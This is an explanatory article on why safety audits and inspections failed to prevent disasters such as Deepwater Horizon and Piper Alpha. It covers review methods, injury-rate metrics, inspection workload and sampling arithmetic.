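# Disasters at organizations that had passed safety audits and inspections

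## How safety reviews work and what a pass means

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig about 40 miles off the coast of Louisiana. The disaster killed 11 people, injured 16 and caused the largest oil spill in US history, with oil running into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* found that, on the day of the explosion, the rig had all the valid documents it needed to show that it complied with international rules and those of the Marshall Islands, where it was registered, and the Coast Guard.

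Companies that run rigs, refineries, reactors, airliners and food plants undergo regular safety reviews. Regulators send inspectors, customers send auditors, and specialist firms issue certificates. Several of the best-documented industrial disasters happened at organizations that had recently passed such a review, in some cases only weeks before. Only some of those organizations had deceived their reviewers. This section defines some terms and describes what reviewers do, to explain how an organization can receive a favorable review despite a serious fault.

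### Audits, inspections and certificates

An audit systematically compares an organization's practices and records with stated criteria and ends in a report. For example, an auditor might compare a refinery's environmental management with the international standard, ISO 14001. An inspection is a direct look at a site, its equipment or its work, usually brief and usually by a regulator. For example, a federal official might visit a rig to check the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency. Certification is a formal declaration that a product, site or management system meets a standard or rule, such as a certificate that a rig meets the international code for mobile drilling units.

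*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish together, distinguishes audits from inspections. An audit needs requirements set beforehand, whereas an inspector may also use professional judgment to apply general requirements. In principle, an inspector therefore has more room to object to something nobody thought to list. According to the vocabulary, a certificate conveys assurance that the organization has met the specified requirements, but this assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. The definition does not use the word "safe". A pass means that a reviewer concluded, on certain dates and from certain evidence, that the organization met the listed requirements. How much a pass shows about safety depends on those requirements and that evidence.

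Reviews also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party review, an organization examines itself. One insecticide plant did this six times between 2007 and a fatal gas release in 2014 (Gyenes, 2021, *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits*). In a second-party review, a customer examines a supplier. The food company Nestlé audited facilities of the Peanut Corporation of America in 2002 and 2006 and rejected the company as a supplier (CIDRAP News, 2009, *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients*). In a third-party review, the examiner is neither the organization under review nor its customer, as when the American Bureau of Shipping surveyed the Deepwater Horizon on behalf of the Marshall Islands.

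Regulators are hard to place in this scheme. ISO/IEC count some of them as second parties because they act for the people who use a product, but ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) counts government agencies as third parties, which is closer to ordinary usage.

An outside consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control still counts as a first party in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. The distinction between first and third parties depends on control, regardless of who pays. A certifying firm can therefore count as a third party even if it depends on the company under review for its fee.

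### The seven steps of a review

A safety review has seven steps. Somebody chooses the criteria, and somebody appoints and pays the reviewer. The reviewer visits and looks at a sample, gathers evidence, and judges it. An authority or a customer accepts the argument that the operation is safe enough, and somebody follows up the findings. Real reviews do not always follow this order, and many have no separate safety argument. Each step can fail even when the others work as intended.

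The criteria are the requirements that a reviewer compares the evidence with. They may come from law, an industry standard or the company's own procedures, and a hazard they leave out will not normally affect the result. In 2011 a private auditor rated Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, "superior" a few weeks before investigators linked its cantaloupes to a deadly *Listeria* outbreak. A congressional committee found that the auditor had graded the farm on basic industry standards and not on the Food and Drug Administration's produce safety guidance, CIDRAP News reported in *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012).

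Auditors generally rely on samples because their time and resources are limited, so confidence in an audit's conclusion depends on how well the auditor chose the samples, according to the 2018 edition of ISO's auditing guidelines. The 2026 edition gives more space to remote auditing, in which the auditor need not be at the site. Sometimes a required visit does not take place. Federal inspectors missed nearly a third of the required inspections of the Deepwater Horizon in its last 28 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil rig missed inspections, records show* (2010).

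ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that an auditor can verify. Much of it comes from the organization under review. Checking that a procedure exists is also much easier than checking that it works, and many audit systems check only that it exists, as the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Audits and Management Audits* (2011) points out. It gives the example of a written instruction to sound the alarm and use the extinguisher in a fire. Workers must also know where the extinguishers are, understand which fires they suit, be willing to act, and cope if the fire gets out of hand, but seeing the instruction gives an auditor no evidence of any of this.

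At the insecticide plant that Gyenes described, an outside auditor in 2007 passed the detection system for methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic gas, because the system existed. Nobody assessed whether it could warn workers in time. When the gas escaped in 2014 and killed four people, the detectors went off, but the plant had set the alarms above the recommended exposure ceiling and had no means of relaying them to staff. A longer audit might not have helped. The plant's own compliance audits between 2012 and 2014 lasted five times as long as the outside one, and they also failed to correct the faults that led to the release.

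A reviewer may lack the knowledge needed to judge the evidence. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that government inspectors at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, saw boric acid deposits on the lid of the reactor vessel but did not realize that they could point to a serious problem. An overall score can also hide the one observation that matters. In March 2008 the inspection firm AIB gave the Peanut Corporation's plant in Georgia 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating, and in April a second firm, NSF, gave it 91 out of 100. Food Engineering, a trade magazine, reported that both firms had noted mold, maintenance problems and a lack of leadership in quality assurance. The nearly identical scores did not confirm that the plant was safe, because both firms had seen the same problems and deducted little for them.

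The Peanut Corporation had chosen and paid its own private inspectors, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. Representative Bart Stupak, who led the congressional inquiry, called it "an obvious and inherent conflict of interest", according to the television station 6abc. Nestlé, which stood to lose by buying bad peanuts, had sent its own auditors to the same company and decided not to buy from it. This one comparison proves little about incentives in general, since Nestlé's auditors came in different years and may have applied stricter criteria, but it fits Stupak's complaint.

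The sixth step, the safety case, applies mainly to complicated systems, where a list of requirements is unlikely to cover every way of failing. The operator argues in writing, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use, and someone else decides whether to accept the argument. The method spread offshore after a fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in 1988. According to a minister's statement to the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard (1990), Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, proposed that operators should keep the main responsibility for safety and set out in writing how they met it. The method's weakness is that the people who write the argument also choose the evidence, and they usually want a particular answer.

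Follow-up is the stage when an audit finding leads to a corrective action, a change that the organization must make in response. ISO's guidelines place follow-up after the completion of the audit, so an auditor can complete an audit before anyone has repaired anything. *The Process Safety Audit* (Allford, 2014) reported on a survey of large multinational companies that run hazardous plants, in which the most troublesome part of auditing was closing audit actions on time and effectively.

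### Three kinds of false pass

A false pass is a favorable review of an organization that had a serious fault at the time, whether or not anyone lied. False passes happen in three ways, which require different remedies.

Sometimes an organization complied with the rules, but the rules didn't cover the danger. The melon farm's rating is an example, at least for the items on the auditor's list. Changing the rating would have required different criteria, because a more honest auditor or twice as many audits would have produced the same result.

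In other cases the organization did not comply, and the reviewer was misled or did not look. Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988, and the fire of July 6, 1988 killed 167 men (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018). Cullen accepted that inspectors only sample, but still judged the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). They had missed clear-cut deficiencies that were easy to find. In such cases the rules may be good, but the review needs a longer inspection, a better-trained inspector, or evidence that the company did not supply.

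The last possibility is that the review found the fault and nobody fixed it. This is a pass only in a loose sense, since the report may be scathing, but the site keeps its permission to operate, and neighbors, customers and most employees see only that. According to Gyenes, in 2003 and again in 2004 outside auditors criticized how BP's Texas City refinery investigated incidents, and an internal report a few months before the explosion of March 2005 warned of deaths within 12 to 18 months. Better auditing would have added little, because the auditors had already reported problems.

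One disaster can involve more than one of these kinds of failure. The Deepwater Horizon had valid certificates and a record of missed inspections, and in the month of the explosion auditors described some of the electrical equipment in its hazardous areas as "severely corroded". Piper Alpha also involved more than one kind. Earlier inspections had found deficiencies, and the authorities had successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, over some of them.

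*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) found similar problems in a broader sample of 44 reports on major accidents. The researchers collected investigators' statements about what audits could have done but didn't, and identified nine failures in four groups. Auditors misread how important a threat was; they responded inadequately as known problems got worse; people were confused about what the audit was for; and auditors concentrated on paperwork or overlooked critical hazards. The last group includes what the researchers call "failing silently", when an audit misses the threat and also praises the organization. The method is limited because investigators, unlike the auditors, know which of a plant's many defects turned out to matter.

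### The main cases

Eight cases recur below. All of them came to light because something went wrong, so they can show how reviews fail, but not how often they fail or how informative a pass is on average. The count of Peanut Corporation victims comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as quoted in *Why would anyone brag about AIB?*, a post on the food safety blog barfblog.

| Case | Year | Harm | Review that came before |
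|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha, oil platform, North Sea | 1988 | 167 dead | Government inspectors visited in June 1987 and June 1988 and missed plain deficiencies |
| Davis-Besse, nuclear plant, Ohio | 2002 | Nobody hurt | The regulator rated the operator a "good performer" in the years when the corrosion was probably under way |
| Texas City, oil refinery, Texas | 2005 | 15 dead, 180 injured | Unfavorable: auditors reported faults, and the refinery kept running |
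| Nimrod XV230, British military aircraft, Afghanistan | 2006 | 14 dead | The Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case for the aircraft |
| Peanut Corporation of America, food processor | 2008–2009 | 714 ill, possibly nine deaths | Two private firms gave the Georgia plant top ratings in March and April 2008 |
| Deepwater Horizon, drilling rig, Gulf of Mexico | 2010 | 11 dead, 16 injured, 87 days of oil | All certificates valid; a federal inspection three weeks earlier found no sign of trouble, as the Los Angeles Times reported |
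| Boeing 737 MAX, airliner | 2018 and 2019 | 346 dead in two crashes | The US aviation regulator certified the aircraft in 2017, leaving part of the work to Boeing's own employees |
| Brumadinho, mining waste dam, Brazil | 2019 | 270 dead | The certification firm TÜV SÜD declared the dam stable in September 2018 |

The near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant hurt nobody and released no radiation. In March 2002, with the reactor shut down for refueling and inspection, the plant's owner discovered that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the six-inch steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the cooling water in, and it was not designed to bear the pressure. The lining had begun to bulge, and GAO noted signs of cracking.

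## Measuring the wrong danger: Deepwater Horizon

BP, the federal regulator and the rig's owner judged safety on the Deepwater Horizon mostly by counting injured workers and checking equipment and records. Even where these measures were accurate, they gave almost no warning of a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas out of a well.

### The blowout

BP was drilling the Macondo well with a rig leased from Transocean, a drilling contractor. By the evening of April 20, 2010, the crew had finished drilling and was securing the well so the rig could leave.

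The Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator at the time, later became the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement. The bureau's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) found that the cement meant to keep oil and gas out of the well had failed. The crew then misread the pressure test that should have revealed the failure. They attributed an abnormal reading to a "bladder effect" and concluded that the cement was sound. Oil and gas flowed into the well for more than 50 minutes before anyone noticed, and the blowout preventer failed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012).

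According to that second report, even a working preventer would probably not have saved the 11 men who died, because gas had already risen past it toward the rig. The preventer might still have kept most of the oil out of the sea. Once the cement had failed, the crew's lives depended on people reading a test correctly and spotting the flow in time.

### The favorable record

In 2009 the Minerals Management Service praised the Deepwater Horizon as a model for the industry, and its inspectors never put the rig on their informal "watch list", the Associated Press reported. Inspectors went aboard on February 17, March 3 and April 1, 2010, and their reports indicated that the blowout preventer was working properly. All the rig's certificates were valid.

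The rig's last citation, in March 2007, was for a pressure washer without proper electrical grounding. Officials told the Associated Press that the agency had withdrawn it on appeal, which would make a discharge of pollutants in August 2003 the last violation. The Los Angeles Times, using correspondence that the government posted some weeks later, reported that BP had fought the citation and lost. On either account, inspectors had found very little wrong with the rig for years. They had found a serious problem in July 2002, when they shut the rig down because the crew had not done required pressure tests on parts of the blowout preventer.

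After the blowout, Transocean told Congress that the regulator had given it "one of its top prizes for safety" in 2009 and had praised a "perfect performance period". The prize appears to have been regional. The regulator's Safety Award for Excellence (SAFE) had district and national winners. Rigzone's *MMS Names SAFE Program Winners in Gulf of Mexico Region* lists Transocean as the best drilling contractor of 2008 in the Lafayette district, one of five in the Gulf, and BP as the winner of production awards in two others. The following spring, Danenberger (2009), then the agency's chief of offshore regulatory programs, named both companies among the national finalists, but neither won, and the national drilling award went to Noble Drilling.

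The Minerals Management Service chose the national award winners using inspection and incident data, along with comments from its district and regional offices. An award therefore mostly reflected inspection results and accident counts that the agency already had, and was not separate evidence of safety.

The rig also had a low rate of injuries. Visiting executives were touring it on the day of the explosion, partly to celebrate that rate, according to the *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) from the Chemical Safety Board, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. The report explains at length why the injury rate was the wrong thing to celebrate.

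### What an injury rate counts

Personal safety means protecting workers from frequent, small accidents such as falls and hand injuries. Process safety means preventing rare, large ones such as explosions and blowouts. The offshore industry's usual measure, the total recordable incident rate, belongs almost entirely to personal safety. It works like this:

rate = (injuries needing more than first aid + cases of restricted work or transfer + lost-time injuries + deaths) × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

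One hundred full-time employees work roughly 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 0.8 means a little under one recordable injury per 100 workers per year.

This formula counts a death once, the same as a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's chief executive, Steven Newman, testified at the later trial that four of the company's workers died in separate accidents within 92 days in 2009 and that it temporarily stopped work on its whole fleet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Transocean CEO*. Transocean also recorded its best-ever incident rate that year. So the measure could improve while more people were dying, even in the kind of accident it was meant to track.

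The difficulty is greater for blowouts because they are so rare. Companies had drilled 25,000 wells in US federal waters over the previous 25 years without a single death from loss of well control, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, the blog of the same Danenberger, who retired from the agency around the end of 2009. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a fatal blowout was one in 25,000 for an average well, and that one rig was ten times as dangerous. After 50 wells, the dangerous rig would still have a 98 percent chance of having had no fatal blowouts, against 99.8 percent for an average rig, so comparing their records would probably not reveal the difference in risk.

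The two kinds of safety also require different work. A company can lower its injury rate with protective gear and attention to trailing cables, but neither improves the cement at the bottom of a well. The Chemical Safety Board lists plants that had good injury records shortly before or after a major accident. At a Phillips chemical plant, workers had gone several million hours without a lost-time injury before explosions killed 23 of them in 1989. On April 2, 2010, 18 days before the Macondo blowout, an explosion killed seven people at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington. A few weeks earlier, the refinery had won a national safety award, which was then given for low injury rates.

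These disasters show that a company can have a low injury rate without having its major hazards under control, but a list of disasters cannot show how often this happens.

Better measures of blowout risk were available. A blowout begins as a kick, an inflow of oil, gas or water into the well, and kicks happen often enough to count. Transocean already recorded how much fluid had entered a well before its crew reacted. In 2009 its crews reacted to 84 percent of kicks before 20 barrels had entered the well. A company could track that figure for each rig to see which crews were slow.

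BP's 2009 scorecard for the Gulf, the "Maroon Book", counted leaks, fires and spills after they happened, but it did not count kicks. It also had lines for overdue equipment tests and completed assessments of major accident risk, but the Chemical Safety Board found no numbers on those lines. The performance contract of BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf included several goals for containing costs and none for process safety.

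In September 2009 Newman wrote to senior managers at Transocean that the indicators meant to give early warning "have nothing to do with actually preventing accidents." He suggested asking the managers of each rig how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion, a question they could answer only by going out on deck. Seven months later the company was still using the same indicators.

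### Tests that were easier than the emergency

Federal rules required crews to test the blowout preventer regularly. But the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found that the rules did not require a test at seabed pressure, or with the loads that a flowing well puts on the drill pipe, and that nobody ran one. The test procedure for the shearing blades assumed nearly ideal conditions at the surface. The preventer had only one set of blades that could both cut the pipe and seal the well, and no sensors to confirm that they had closed. In April, inspectors recorded that the preventer was working, but it had only passed a test much easier than a blowout.

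The Minerals Management Service's *MMS Deepwater Drilling Rig Inspection Report* partly shows what more inspections would have found. A week after the explosion, the Secretary of the Interior sent every federal inspector in the Gulf to examine the other deepwater rigs with blowout preventers on the seabed, and told them to concentrate on preventer tests, leaks and well-control drills. They found four violations across 29 rigs. One crew had tested its preventer from only one of its two control stations. Another rig had flammable material in a scrap bin, a hole in the floor beside a pump pipe, and expired eyewash bottles.

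The other rigs may have been in good order. However, the National Academy committee suspected that preventers on other deepwater rigs shared the design weaknesses it had found at Macondo, and an inspector checking compliance with the existing rules could not detect those weaknesses. The inspectors in this exercise had good reason to be suspicious and still found almost nothing, so extra inspections of the Deepwater Horizon with the same checklist would probably not have found much either.

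### Fewer visits and almost no surprises

Even so, inspectors missed many of the rig's monthly inspections. Yearly figures printed in the Los Angeles Times add up to 18 visits in the rig's last 28 months, which leaves 10 months, or 36 percent, without one. The agency first told the Associated Press that inspectors had made 26 visits in the 64 months since January 2005, then raised the figure to 48, which would still mean that they skipped a quarter of the monthly inspections. They had made all 40 monthly inspections in the rig's first 40 months in the Gulf.

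Officials said inspectors might skip a rig in bad weather or when it was moving between jobs. According to RigData, a firm that tracks offshore activity, the Deepwater Horizon had worked 93 percent of the time since starting its first well, so moves can explain only a small part of the gap. It was also unclear how binding the monthly schedule was. In interviews for the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), nobody at the agency could produce a written order for it.

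The more likely explanation is workload. The Gulf had 55 inspectors, who were supposed to visit 90 drilling rigs every month and about 3,500 production platforms every year. If each inspector went alone, that was about 83 visits a year per inspector, nearly all by helicopter. In 2009 inspectors went alone 41 percent of the time. On each of the three visits to the Deepwater Horizon in 2010, they stayed for two hours or less.

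Surprise inspections had almost disappeared. Russell Gold of The Wall Street Journal analyzed federal data and found that inspectors made only about three unannounced visits a year to deepwater drilling rigs over the decade. They had made none to deepwater production platforms since 2004, although the law required periodic unannounced inspections. IRE's *Surprise inspections at oil rigs have dwindled in last decade* reports, from the same analysis, that the share of deepwater facility inspections that were unannounced fell from about one in nine in 2000 to about one in 80 in 2009. The number of producing deepwater wells rose from 256 to 602 in the same period.

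The U.S. Department of the Interior found several reasons for the decline. Coast Guard security rules required inspectors to give 24 hours' notice before visiting some facilities. For the rest, a 2007 directive called for warnings 20 minutes and five minutes before arrival, while an earlier directive had called for only the five-minute warning. Helicopter pilots had to call ahead before landing in any case, and some companies had special notification arrangements with the agency. Several inspectors said that operators stopped work in certain areas while inspectors were aboard. In a survey, 90 percent of inspectors saw a critical need for more unannounced visits. *Offshore Safety Inspections Were Compromised* (Rowell, 2010) reports that Danenberger told the Journal surprise inspections were "not what anybody wanted". The Deepwater Horizon's last inspection was announced in advance.

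An unannounced inspection would have been very unlikely to fall on the evening when the crew misread the pressure test. Surprise inspections are more useful for catching bad habits, such as switching off alarms, that a crew could hide with a day's notice. The US Coast Guard reported that, according to the rig's chief electronics technician, it was standard practice to set some gas detectors not to sound an alarm, so that they wouldn't wake sleeping crew members. The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown system.

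The rig's flag state, the Marshall Islands, left all its inspections of the rig to the American Bureau of Shipping and Det Norske Veritas. Both are classification societies, private organizations that set technical standards for ships and survey them. The Marshall Islands sent none of its own officials aboard to check their work, and the US Coast Guard concluded that the country had "effectively abdicated its vessel inspection responsibilities". When the Coast Guard itself examined foreign rigs, it only verified certificates, tested safety devices and watched emergency drills.

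The drills show how much such an examination could miss. According to the records, both the marine crew and the drilling crew had done everything the rules required. But the drilling crew nearly always stayed on the drill floor during evacuation drills, and contractors' employees were excused. One officer testified that the rig's crews had never practiced for a blowout and an evacuation together.

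### What the companies knew

BP and Transocean knew that maintenance on the rig was behind schedule. In September 2009 BP completed an audit of the rig that found 390 overdue maintenance jobs, amounting to 3,545 hours of work, and called the backlog excessive. At a hearing in 2010, BP's lawyer asked Stephen Bertone, Transocean's chief engineer on the rig, how many of the jobs the crew had since completed. Bertone did not have the number, according to Lin and Cart in *Gulf oil spill*. He said the rig had been due for an overhaul of its engines, thrusters and drilling systems at a shipyard in early 2011.

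In March 2010 Lloyd's Register, another classification society, reviewed the rig's safety culture. Transocean required everyone aboard to hand in a daily card describing a safe or unsafe act, and used the cards as one of its early-warning indicators. Crew members told the reviewers that they feared punishment over the cards, and that the daily quota produced pointless observations that obscured real concerns. Safety meetings focused on how many cards the crew had filled in. The review found, in effect, that one of the company's main safety indicators was unreliable. Lloyd's Register held its closing meeting on March 16, but its summary for Transocean's whole North American division is dated July 2, more than ten weeks after the explosion.

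The April 2010 audit that described electrical equipment as "severely corroded" also found that the rig had no proper system for tracking such equipment in areas where gas might collect. The US Coast Guard could not establish what ignited the gas, but named electrical equipment as a likely source.

Most of this concerned the rig and its crew in general and had little to do with the state of the well. Two earlier kicks were the closest warnings of the disaster, and neither led to a change on the Deepwater Horizon.

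In December 2009 oil and gas surged up a well under Sedco 711, a Transocean rig working for Shell in the North Sea. The crew had trusted a barrier because it had passed a test. On April 5, 2010, Transocean prepared an advisory for its Gulf rigs with new wording for the well-control manual: "Do not be complacent because the reservoir has been isolated and inflow tested." The crew at Macondo made almost exactly this mistake 15 days later. The Chemical Safety Board found that the advisory never reached them. It arrived by email while the manager responsible for forwarding it was on vacation, and neither he nor his stand-in passed it on. Transocean also put it in an electronic library, where employees would learn of it only if they had signed up for notices.

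The second kick was at Macondo, on March 8, 2010. The well flowed for about 30 minutes before the crew noticed, and 35 barrels came in. BP's engineers studied the geology and the pressures, but neither company investigated why the crew had been so slow. BP's rules required an entry in its incident reporting system, but nobody made one. The BP manager in charge of the well team later said he had not known of the requirement. Federal inspectors came aboard five days before the kick and again 24 days after. According to the Los Angeles Times, their reports list no kick after October 2008.

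None of the documents required anyone to stop the work. An auditor could list overdue jobs, but BP and Transocean decided whether to keep drilling, and the rig remained legally fit to operate. The findings also reached different people at different times. An engineer looking at the maintenance backlog could expect repairs at an upcoming shipyard visit, and a manager reading about resentment over safety cards had no particular reason to connect it with cement. The April audit left at most a few weeks for repairs before the blowout. Some of the companies' internal papers became public only when a federal court posted them online almost three years later.

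### The bonuses and the defense

Despite the blowout, Transocean's recordable incident rate for 2010 was 0.74, better than its target for the year before, because the 11 deaths added at most 11 cases to the count for its entire fleet. The company's bonus formula gave senior executives a payout of 115 percent on the safety part of their bonuses. A board committee set the injury component to zero because of the deaths, which still left a payout of 67.4 percent on the safety part. The company called 2010 its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the dead, according to the Chemical Safety Board.

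Transocean and BP could reply that their records had been good by the measures then in use. Newman testified to the rig's "exemplary track record". BP's chief executive at the time, Tony Hayward, told employees that injuries and deaths had been falling before the accident, which he called "a terrible exception". Danenberger also defends the awards, pointing out that companies could not nominate themselves and that the regulator considered its inspectors' opinions as well as the numbers. By his account, BP's production platforms had an almost perfect record in 2009, but the agency gave the national award to Devon Energy because of weaker compliance in BP's drilling and inspectors' doubts about it. He understood, though, that BP was the leading candidate for the next award, due in May 2010, but the agency canceled the ceremony.

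The companies' defense is true but incomplete. It helps explain why so many people were reassured without being lied to, but it is weaker as an excuse. BP had already seen low injury rates precede a fatal explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, and Newman had dismissed his own company's indicators in writing. Both companies also used a more comprehensive approach to major hazards in the North Sea, where Britain and Norway required it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*. A senior BP manager told Chemical Safety Board investigators that the company was "just getting started" with its newer safety system in the Gulf.

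## Short visits and small samples: Piper Alpha

A government inspector visited Piper Alpha, an oil platform about 120 miles northeast of Aberdeen, in June 1988, the month before the fire that killed 167 men. An important part of what failed was the paperwork for tracking repairs, which had already contributed to a man's death in 1987. An inspector could read this paperwork and ask about it, whereas no routine inspection could detect the weaknesses in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer.

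### The missing valve

Piper Alpha had two pumps for condensate, a liquid that separates from natural gas and is mostly propane. One pump ran while the other was on standby. On July 6 the standby pump, pump A, was shut down for maintenance. Workers had also removed its relief valve, which protects the pump against excessive pressure, and fitted a metal plate over the open pipe. They did not finish the valve job by the end of the day shift, and nobody tested the plate for leaks.

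At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped, and the night shift could not restart it. The operators knew that pump A was awaiting repairs that had not begun, so starting pump A seemed reasonable. They did not know that the valve was missing. Its place was one floor up, about 8 meters above the pump and 15 meters to the side, where nobody standing at the pump would easily notice the gap. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate leaked out in 30 seconds, according to Macleod and Richardson, and it exploded at about 10 p.m.

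Burning oil then heated the gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, and the first of these burst 20 minutes later. The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual so that divers would not be sucked into the intakes, and nobody could get through the smoke to start them. About 80 men died in the living quarters, waiting for instructions. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or jumped into the sea.

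Most of the equipment sank and key witnesses died, so this account is the one that Lord Cullen's inquiry judged most likely.

### What the permits were for

A permit to work is a written authorization for one job. Before a mechanic opens a pump, someone responsible for running the plant signs a form that identifies the equipment and the precautions, and both of them sign it when the job ends. Because all permits come from a central point, whoever issues them can see when two jobs conflict or a machine has been taken apart.

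The two jobs on pump A had separate permits, and neither referred to the other. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a condensed version of Cullen's findings, the supervisor of the valve job suspended his permit for the night and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how far the work had got. Nobody mentioned the valve at the shift handover or in the logs. The crew kept suspended permits in the safety office, filed by trade rather than location, so even an operator who looked for pump A's permits could have missed one.

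Such lapses were common. Permits often lacked signatures or gas test results. Operators often signed off jobs without looking at the worksite, and supervisors left permits on the control room desk instead of handing them over in person as they should have. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived, recalled going to the control room for a signature, finding nobody there, and getting coffee while he waited for an operator to come back, according to the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018).

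Rae also said that Occidental, the operator, normally shut the platform down for three to six weeks in summer to test its relief valves. In 1988 Occidental kept the platform producing during the work. With the plant running, the crew depended on the permits to know which equipment was safe to start.

### The warnings Occidental had

On September 7, 1987, a contractor's rigger named Sutherland fell to his death from a canopy above a pump during maintenance. The Department of Energy, which then regulated offshore safety, investigated, and Occidental pleaded guilty to a safety offense. The charge mentioned poor communication between the day and night shifts, and the inquiry report blamed shortcomings in the permit system, as the MP Ken Eastham told the House of Commons (Hansard 1991). Early in 1988, a maintenance technician criticized the permit system at a meeting with senior managers. Occidental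 made no substantial improvement after either warning.

The company made only limited checks on its permits. The platform's lead safety operator monitored them and reported no problems. Managers concluded from this that there were none, and they never ordered an independent review. Cullen did not think they were cynical. *Risk-Based Safety Management Auditing* (Blackmore and Shannon, 1995) quotes him as saying that Occidental's top men "said and believed all the right things" but did not make sure that the necessary actions were carried out.

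The lack of reports from the safety operator was weak evidence that the permits were in order, because he would also have had nothing to report if he shared the crew's habits or did not go to the worksites. The managers could have told these situations apart by sending someone from outside the platform to follow a few jobs from start to finish.

Occidental's reviewers did find other dangers. A fire protection audit in 1983 recommended that the crew stop leaving the fire pumps on manual whenever divers were in the water, but the crew kept doing it. About a year before the disaster, an engineering report warned managers that a large gas fire could make it hard to evacuate the platform. The managers thought such a fire was unlikely and relied on the existing protection.

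### The inspector's visit

The length of the June 1988 inspection is unclear. The Labour MP Frank Dobson said in the same 1991 debate that the Department of Energy held no information on the hours its inspectors spent on each visit. He had earlier asked about an inspection of Piper Alpha in February 1984, and the minister replied that the figure was not available (Hansard (1990)). Without such records, the department would have struggled to judge how thorough its inspections were.

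John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told the Commons that Cullen had found the inspections focused too much on hardware and not enough on how companies managed safety. According to Hansard (1988), a certifying authority, separate from the inspectors, was responsible for checking whether the platform's structure could withstand fire, and it surveyed the platform every year under a five-year certificate. The steel had no fireproofing, and Occidental's managers knew that it could fail within 10 to 15 minutes in a big gas fire.

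Cullen found a "striking contrast" between the results of the 1987 and 1988 inspections and the evidence his inquiry heard, Oil & Gas Journal reported. An inspector could have found several of the faults described in that evidence by checking the platform's records or asking for the latest test results. In May 1988, a month before the last inspection, tests showed that about half the sprinkler heads in the module where the fire was later worst were blocked. The rules called for weekly evacuation drills, but the records for one six-month period showed only 13. The crew had not held a full shutdown drill in three years.

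The department was short of staff. There were 217 installations in the North Sea at the time. Dobson said there were eight full-time field inspectors in November 1990 and six the following March, or one for every 27 to 36 installations. Eastham, citing Cullen's report, said that two in five inspectors' posts had been empty for two years before the disaster, and another MP said half (Hansard's *North Sea Safety*). Ministers replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, but one of them called 60 the "complement", which normally means the number of posts, filled or not.

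Cullen agreed that "persistent undermanning" and inadequate guidance had harmed the inspections, but he doubted that more visits of the same kind would have been an effective check on how operators managed safety. A comparison with the Gulf of Mexico partly supports him. If the North Sea inspectors visited every installation once a year, each made at most 36 visits, less than half the workload of Gulf inspectors in 2009. The comparison is rough because North Sea platforms were often much larger, but workload alone does not explain why an inspector would miss a month-old test result.

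Wakeham defended the inspector, saying that Cullen thought it unfair to blame a man who had done a competent job within the existing framework. He added that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of the inspections "in its own terms". This second claim is hard to reconcile with Cullen's verdict that the inspections were of little use as a test of safety, and Wakeham was defending his own department. His defense of the inspector is more persuasive, because an inspector can competently carry out a visit that the department has designed badly.

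### What 20 clean permits prove

A small sample can easily miss a fault. Suppose that 5 percent of a platform's permits are faulty and an inspector picks 20 at random. Each has a 95 percent chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. With 60 permits, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

| Share of permits that are faulty | Chance that 20 are all clean | Chance that 60 are all clean |
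|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | practically zero |

By the same arithmetic, if 14 percent of the permits were faulty, an inspector would have about a 5 percent chance of drawing 20 clean ones. Twenty clean permits are therefore good evidence against widespread faults, but they do little to show that the system works.

On Piper Alpha, however, the faults were common. Nobody has published an exact rate, but if one permit in five had lacked a signature or a gas test, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have included at least one. Bad luck in sampling is therefore a poor explanation for why the inspection missed these faults. Either the inspector looked at very few permits, or the ones he saw were not typical, or he did not see the omissions as a sign of something serious. Cullen had already allowed for sampling when he called the inspection "superficial".

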